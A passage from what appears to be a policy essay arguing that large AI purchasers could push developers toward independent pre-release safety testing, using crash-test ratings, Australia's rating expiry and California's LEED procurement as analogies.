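AI buyers could copy this arrangement at little cost. The insurers' $600 million averages about $23 million a year, roughly 0.03% of what customers would pay Anthropic in a year at its third-quarter rate. Companies that insure businesses against mistakes by AI agents would have a similar interest in accurate tests. But AI testing could cost more than crash testing, and evaluators would still need developers' permission to study a closed model before release.

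A crash rating can stay valid for longer than an AI test result because car models change more slowly. IIHS (2026) notes that its poor rating for the 1996 Chevrolet Blazer applied to models built from 1995 to 2004. Developers replace frontier AI models so quickly that evaluators have to start before release. Buyers could also adapt Australia's expiry date for crash ratings by having a test result expire when the developer changes the model. Unlike the Department of War's 30-day target, this rule would reward a recent test instead of a recent release.

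One advantage of fast replacement is that improvements reach users sooner. After 23 years, only 64% of cars on American roads had a good rating in IIHS's oldest crash test, according to IIHS's *Automakers accelerate push to make vehicles safer* (2019). But many AI customers upgrade within weeks. If buyers persuaded developers to make models safer, most customers could have the safer version within a few months.

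Frontier AI has fewer suppliers than the car market. When Australia shortened its limit to three years, 58 car models on sale still qualified, so the government had plenty of choice. A strict rule for frontier models might leave two or three suppliers, or none. But buyers would have to change the conduct of only a handful of companies.

The Californian precedent may help most with the shortage of AI evaluators. Evaluators such as METR lack capacity, much as California once lacked architects who knew LEED. If several large buyers announced a date from which they would require outside evaluations, evaluators would have a reason to hire and train people before then. Simcoe and Toffel warn that government purchasing can also lock a market into one standard, which is especially risky if the suppliers wrote it to avoid stricter rules. Buyers could reduce that risk by requiring an independent evaluation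 that isn't tied to any developer's framework.
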